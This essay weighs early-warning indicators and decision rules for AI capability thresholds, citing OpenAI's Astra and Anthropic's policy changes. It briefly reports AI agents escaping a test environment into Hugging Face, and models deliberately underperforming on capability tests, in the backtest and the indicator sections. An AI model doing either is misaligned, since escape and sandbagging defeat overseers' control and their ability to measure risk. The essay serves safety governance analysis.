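Incidents can reveal abilities that nobody thought to test, but many of them are evidence of users' intent rather than the model's ability. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) mentions five cases disclosed by Anthropic in which people hid their locations and tried to get Claude's help making pathogens or toxins more dangerous. The number of such cases can rise because more people use the model or the company gets better at catching them, even if the model's abilities stay the same.

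Raj Panjabi, formerly the White House's top biosecurity official, argues that the useful question is what the model could and could not help such a person do. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, proposes three observable triggers and pairs each with an action:

- Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement. The action is independent testing of models before release.
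- Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory. The action is to watermark and trace the output of biological design tools.
- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. The action is to expand screening at DNA suppliers and remotely operated laboratories.

Panjabi's model is a decision his team made in 2023, when H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. The team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would trigger action. They checked the hospital data, found no unusual rise in cases, and did not alert the president. Agreeing on a trigger in advance can prevent false alarms as well as missed warnings.

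The AI triggers are harder to use because some of the actions must be taken before the triggers can work. A supplier cannot tell that AI designed a sequence unless watermarking or tracing is already in place. By the time somebody orders a dangerous sequence, the design already exists, so this trigger gives advance notice of an attack but not of the model's ability. The first and third triggers mainly concern people without expertise, so they would be less useful for Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns well-resourced teams.

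### Forecasts and scaling trends

Forecasts can give the longest notice, and anyone can check them afterwards, but recent ones about task length look too low. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. If that doubles every four months, it will reach about 78 hours by the end of December, and even at the old rate of doubling every seven months, it will reach 35. By March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

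In an informal poll, ten METR staff members gave on average a 29% chance that the longest time horizon would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026. But even the slower of the two extrapolations from Opus 4.6 passes 32 hours by then.

If this bias continues, a company that waits until the median forecast shows a crossing will usually act too late. It could instead act when forecasters give a 10% chance that one of the next two models will cross the threshold. This would cause more false alarms, but it would allow for the fact that forecasters have tended to predict crossings too late.

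Developers can also forecast a larger model's abilities from smaller models. They train a series of models at increasing scale, fit a curve to the loss, and predict the loss of a larger model before training it. They then need a second curve that relates loss to the dangerous ability, and this curve is less reliable. A forecast based on loss would have missed most of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3, because much of it came from reinforcement learning.

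### Backtesting the indicators on Critical cybersecurity

OpenAI's experience with Astra allows a small backtest. In the table below, an alarm means that OpenAI's next major model may reach the Critical level. An alarm for GPT-5.6 Sol is correct because Astra came next, and an alarm for GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 is false. Notice is the time between the alarm and 6 August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical for Astra.

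| Indicator | First alarm | Days of notice | False alarms | Who can check it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated hacking puzzles (the old method) | GPT-5.5, April | 98 or more | 1 | OpenAI | It cannot tell later models apart |
| Google's tracked levels | None | None | 0 | Google | No level covers cybersecurity |
| Intermediate level: parts of an exploit against a current browser | GPT-5.6 Sol, June | 37 to 66 | 0 or 1 | OpenAI, testers with access | The model underperforms, or suddenly solves the last hard step |
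| Two-month time horizon | None | None | 0 | METR, usually after release | General ability lags behind a specialised skill |
| Complete attack in a long trial | Astra, August | 0 | 0 | Testers with access, software makers | It detects the crossing itself |
| Logs of agents' behaviour | 26 May or 26 June | 72 or 41 | Unknown | OpenAI | Nobody connects the event with a threshold |
| Public incident reports | 21 July | 16 | Unknown | Anyone, after disclosure | Disclosure comes late |
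| Forecasts: the Five Eyes warning | June | 37 to 66 | Unknown | Anyone | It names no developer or model |

The intermediate level has the best combination of advance warning and accuracy, but this is partly because the backtest defines it with knowledge of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. Irregular found that GPT-5.5 had already discovered the most severe flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found, so GPT-5.5 might have set off the same alarm. Even with no false alarms in three models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level.

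The two-month horizon limit was far from triggering a warning. Extrapolating from Opus 4.6 gives a horizon of about 34 hours by August, a tenth of the limit. This is not quite a fair test, since the proposal concerns AI research, but it shows that a limit on general ability can miss a specialised danger.

A warning set at a time horizon of 16 hours might have been triggered on 8 May, when METR published its measurement of an early Claude Mythos Preview along with the notice about unreliable results. That was 90 days before OpenAI suspected Astra. But OpenAI would have had to act on a competitor's result, because METR had not published a horizon for GPT-5.5. The warning would also have counted as false here, since OpenAI's next model was GPT-5.6 Sol.

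If the experts who thought OpenAI's research model had already reached Critical were right, all of these notice periods would be at least 26 days shorter. The intermediate level would have given at most 11 to 40 days' notice, and the public incident report would have come after the model had reached Critical.

No comparable backtest is possible for the higher weapons threshold, because none of the three companies has said a model reached it. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes the warning signs in cybersecurity as relatively clear and biological risk as harder to observe and measure. The same indicators would probably do worse in biology.

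### Combining indicators that fail for different reasons

Several indicators together are much more reliable than one, provided they do not all fail at once. Suppose three indicators each miss 30% of threshold crossings and raise a false alarm for 20% of harmless models, independently of one another. If a company responds to a single alarm, it misses only 2.7% of crossings but reacts to 49% of harmless models. If it waits for two alarms, it misses 22% and reacts to 10%. But if all three always fail together, for example because a model deliberately underperforms on tests, the company misses 30% under either rule.

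A developer could choose a set as follows:

1. List the routes by which a model could reach the threshold, and the first observable sign on each route.
2. Estimate how long the safeguards will take to build, and do not rely on indicators that give less notice than that.
3. For each remaining indicator, write down the event most likely to make it fail.
4. Choose at least three that would fail for different reasons, including one that outsiders can check without the company's help.
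5. Try the set on earlier models, then fix the alert scores before testing the next one.
6. Replace an indicator while it can still distinguish between models, and run the old and new versions together for at least one release.

A set of cybersecurity indicators could combine agent logs, outside forecasts, and trials that record partial exploits. Staff could overlook the logs, a new training method could make the forecasts wrong, and a model could underperform in the trials. Someone responsible for thresholds would have to read the logs, which apparently did not happen at OpenAI in May and June. A second exploit benchmark would add little, because a model that underperformed on one would probably underperform on the other.

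For biology, Anthropic could repeat one harmless design task with each new model, record the time taken and the corrections needed, and combine the results with outside forecasts and reports from DNA suppliers. Expert teams may avoid commercial suppliers, so the design task would matter more at the higher tier.

For AI research, METR's fixed task could complement records of how often staff step in and an index of overall progress. Scores on the fixed task could reach their maximum, staff could step in less often only because they had become less careful, and extra computing power could raise the index without any help from AI. An outside evaluator can run the fixed task on a public model but would need the company's cooperation to test an internal one.

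## Deciding what to do when a threshold cannot be ruled out

Even a good set of indicators will often leave a developer unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. At the first tier, companies protected models by default when they were unsure. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had done this alone and at reasonable cost, but might not be able to at higher levels. It added that some of the protections it had once planned for those levels might be impossible without collective action.

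### What the higher-tier safeguards cost

For both novel weapons and automated AI research, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4. This is the second-highest level on RAND's scale for protecting model weights, and it should withstand very capable state attackers. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. For automated research, Anthropic also wants protection against a company's own insiders, including its chief executive.

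These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them alone. The security a company needs depends on who might attack it. If companies and states all joined a credible safety regime, Anthropic would not count them as threats to each other's model weights, so an agreement could make the safeguards cheaper.

Anthropic's policy does not estimate how long SL4 takes to build, but its February 2026 roadmap set a goal of "leveling up across the board" on security by 1 July 2027, 16 months after publication. That goal may not amount to SL4. Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* shows that the roadmap also anticipated that automated AI research could arrive as soon as early 2027, so the security upgrade could come up to six months too late. For comparison, Anthropic first defined its first-tier safeguards in September 2023, revised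 them in October 2024 and put them into use in May 2025, 20 months after first defining them. RAND described SL5, the next level up from SL4, as "currently not possible" and expected that it would need help from the national security community.

Precautions also burden users. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended, and that its monitors might stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

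### A rule for acting under uncertainty

A simple rule shows when such costs are worth paying. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *C* the cost of the safeguard, and *L* the loss that the safeguard would avoid if the model has crossed. The developer should act when the expected loss avoided is greater than the cost:

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *L*

The numbers in this table are invented, and the units could be anything that measures costs and losses on one scale, such as billions of dollars.

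| Safeguard | Cost | Loss avoided | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, moderate loss | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Expensive, moderate loss | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Expensive, large loss | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Expensive, very large loss | 20 | 10,000 | 0.2% |

"We cannot rule it out" could describe a model with a 3% chance of having crossed the threshold or one with a 60% chance. The difference hardly matters when the rule requires action at 1%, because almost any model that a developer fails to clear will be above 1%, so applying the safeguard by default gives the same answer as the rule. If the safeguard costs 20 times as much and the possible loss stays the same, the rule requires action only at 20%, and the safeguard is justified at 60% but not at 3%. The developer then needs an estimate of the probability, which few of the tests at this tier can supply.

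The default makes sense again if the possible loss grows at least as fast as the cost. That is plausible for weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19, but estimates of such losses could easily differ by a factor of ten. So two people who agree about a model's abilities could still disagree about whether to act.

The loss avoided also depends on how well the safeguard works. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk a model out of its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share that got through therefore fell by about four-fifths, to 8.5%. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Refusals alone may therefore avoid much less of the loss than the tests suggest, which is a good reason for OpenAI to add classifiers and account monitoring.

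The longer a safeguard takes to build, the earlier a developer has to decide whether to build it. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that a developer's best model crosses the threshold, and that the rule requires action when the chance of a crossing before the safeguard is ready reaches 20%. If the safeguard takes one month to install, that chance is only 5%, and the developer can wait. If it takes 16 months, the chance is 56% (1 − 0.95¹⁶), and the developer should already be building it. When a safeguard is both expensive and slow to build, the developer has a reason to wait for better evidence and a reason to start without it. One way to reconcile the two is to begin with cheap or temporary measures and keep testing.

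### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI did roughly this with Astra. When it announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, it paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also isolated its test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption of the model's weights. Monitors read the model's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent, including during training and evaluation.

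All this happened 25 days before OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Boaz Barak as writing, "Proud that we are erring on the side of caution."

OpenAI had paused training earlier for a different reason. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on 30 July that Altman had said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training. The company came to suspect that Astra was Critical a week after that report. Smaller-scale work resumed under stricter controls after the two-week pause, but OpenAI kept some larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra on hold longer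 and restarted the main one on 28 August.

The accident therefore caused the two-week pause, and the capability tests caused the restrictions of 7 August. Their effects overlapped, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Astra's delay came from the suspicion that it had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI would still have held back some of the training without that suspicion.

The default held up in its first use at the higher tier, though in a fairly mild form. OpenAI slowed Astra without stopping all work on it, and had to act on suspicion for less than four weeks. It could settle the question quickly because its experts could check whether an exploit worked. Biology has no such check, so the same doubt could last for years. A temporary restriction could then become permanent and much more burdensome.

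Some protections are little enough of a burden that developers can use them before they suspect a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI concluded from later testing that the safeguards it already used in its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Applying all of those safeguards during the evaluation would have made it a worse measure of what the models could do. But developers can use monitoring to keep an agent inside its test environment while still letting it attempt the test.

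### Anthropic's move to overall risk reports

Anthropic changed the default. Its earlier policies contained if-then commitments, which required the company to have certain safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability.

Since February 2026, Anthropic has published a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the models' abilities, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on comparing the risk from Anthropic's models with the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve it.

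Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its protection matches theirs.

Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, defined as those that Anthropic has concluded are over the threshold for automated AI research. Crossing the novel-weapons threshold would not trigger either promise. Nor would they apply if Anthropic merely could not rule out that a model had crossed the AI research threshold. The earlier policy, by contrast, required evidence that a model was below a threshold.

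In practice, Anthropic has been more cautious than this wording requires. It restricted biology research in the public version of Claude Mythos 5 even though it had ruled that the model had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold. This fits the decision rule, since a partial safeguard can be worth its drawbacks even when the probability that a model has crossed the threshold is well below 50%. It also means outsiders can no longer use the ruling to predict which protections a model will have.

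### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic attributed the change mainly to ambiguous evidence and competition. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic could take precautions on evidence like this, but found it too weak to persuade other companies and governments to act.

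Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argued that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It had considered defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but rejected the idea because it would undermine the policy's purpose.

The decision rule can account for the argument about rivals. In the example with a cost of 20 and a loss of 1,000, a company should act once the probability reaches 2%. Suppose that rivals have equally capable models without safeguards, and that 90% of the harm would happen through those models anyway. The company's safeguard then avoids a loss of only 100, so the company should act once the probability reaches 20%.

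If three such companies each reason this way, none will act until the probability reaches 20%. Acting together would cost them 60 and avoid the full loss of 1,000, so as a group they should act at 6%. This supports Anthropic's view that the industry needs common rules. The argument is a weaker excuse for a company to do less alone, because the 90% is a guess and every company has a commercial reason to guess high. It applies mainly to misuse. When a company's own agents escape from a test, as OpenAI's did, its own safeguards can prevent the harm whatever its rivals do.

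### The case for keeping an inconvenient commitment

Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic's safety levels had mattered because they bound the company to do what it had agreed to do, even if that proved expensive, or at least to admit that it had not. A "strong argument" is a much looser requirement, because a company can always produce an argument it finds convincing if a release is important enough. He also pointed out that the policy's promises do not cover the situation he considered most likely, in which a close competitor has weaker safety measures.

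In his review of the August Risk Report, Mowshowitz argued that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing should not count, because "that is what commitments are for". He accepts that a company may relax a rule if it has good evidence, since otherwise nobody would dare write a strict one. But he wants a much higher bar for changing rules, especially in response to a pending event.

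The complaint reached a wider audience just before Anthropic's stock-market debut in November 2026. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the coalition accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause.

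The critics are right that pressure to release a model can bias the company's own estimates. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having crossed the threshold, and a safeguard that costs 5 would avoid a loss of 100. The company should act once the chance reaches 5%, so it should act now. But managers under pressure to release the model might honestly put the chance at 5% and the cost at 10. They would then need a 10% chance before acting, and would do nothing. Neither error is large, and outsiders would struggle to prove either one. A commitment made before anyone knew which model it would delay is less subject to this bias.

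Binding commitments can also require safeguards that cost more than their expected benefit. If the chance of crossing a threshold is 2%, a safeguard that costs 20 and would avoid a loss of 100 has an expected benefit of only 2. GovAI judged that honesty about constraints was better than keeping commitments that a company would not follow, although it worried that other developers would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz admits that he was wrong to doubt the Risk Reports, which disclosed more than he had expected. He also thinks that Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions so far look good.

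A developer could commit to act on the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, without waiting for proof. For example, it could promise in advance to restrict access at a 5% chance and to stop training at 25%, and let an outside panel make the estimate. The estimate would still be uncertain, but the people making it would not be the ones who wanted to release the model. Anthropic's policy already lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report, though the Trust did not request one for the August report.

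### A delay without a threshold

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic slowed down without saying that any model had reached a threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the company's chief executive, called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued that companies needed to slow down enough to get through the current period safely. According to the decision quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

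Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to cost the company much.

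Amodei described a six-week delay as very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought this estimate slightly too low. The two assessments are compatible because Anthropic delayed one training run while its other research continued.

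The estimate does not measure what the company might gain in security, a main purpose of the delay. Six weeks of concentrated work could make the next model harder to steal. But higher-tier security takes much longer than that, and a January start would come nearly six months before the July 2027 goal in Anthropic's February roadmap.

Anthropic is also trying out a shorter delay, which could have a larger effect if repeated. The company waits 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland's group estimates that continuing this throughout a period of rapid AI progress would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to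 five months. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

When thresholds are ambiguous, it is also easier for a developer to decide whether a new model is significantly more capable than the last one, which is all a waiting period requires, than whether it could replace the whole research staff. The developer also knows in advance how long the delay will be. But a fixed wait does not make a dangerous model safe, so the developer would still need a way to decide whether to continue when the wait ended.

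Amodei also wants governments to be able to block training or release when a model poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects that such a law would inevitably involve disputed judgements, given the state of risk assessment, but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

Outsiders have few ways to verify a voluntary delay. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computing power to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had welcomed earlier temporary slowdowns but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic could partly meet that demand by publishing,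 before January, the security and alignment results it would require before starting the run.
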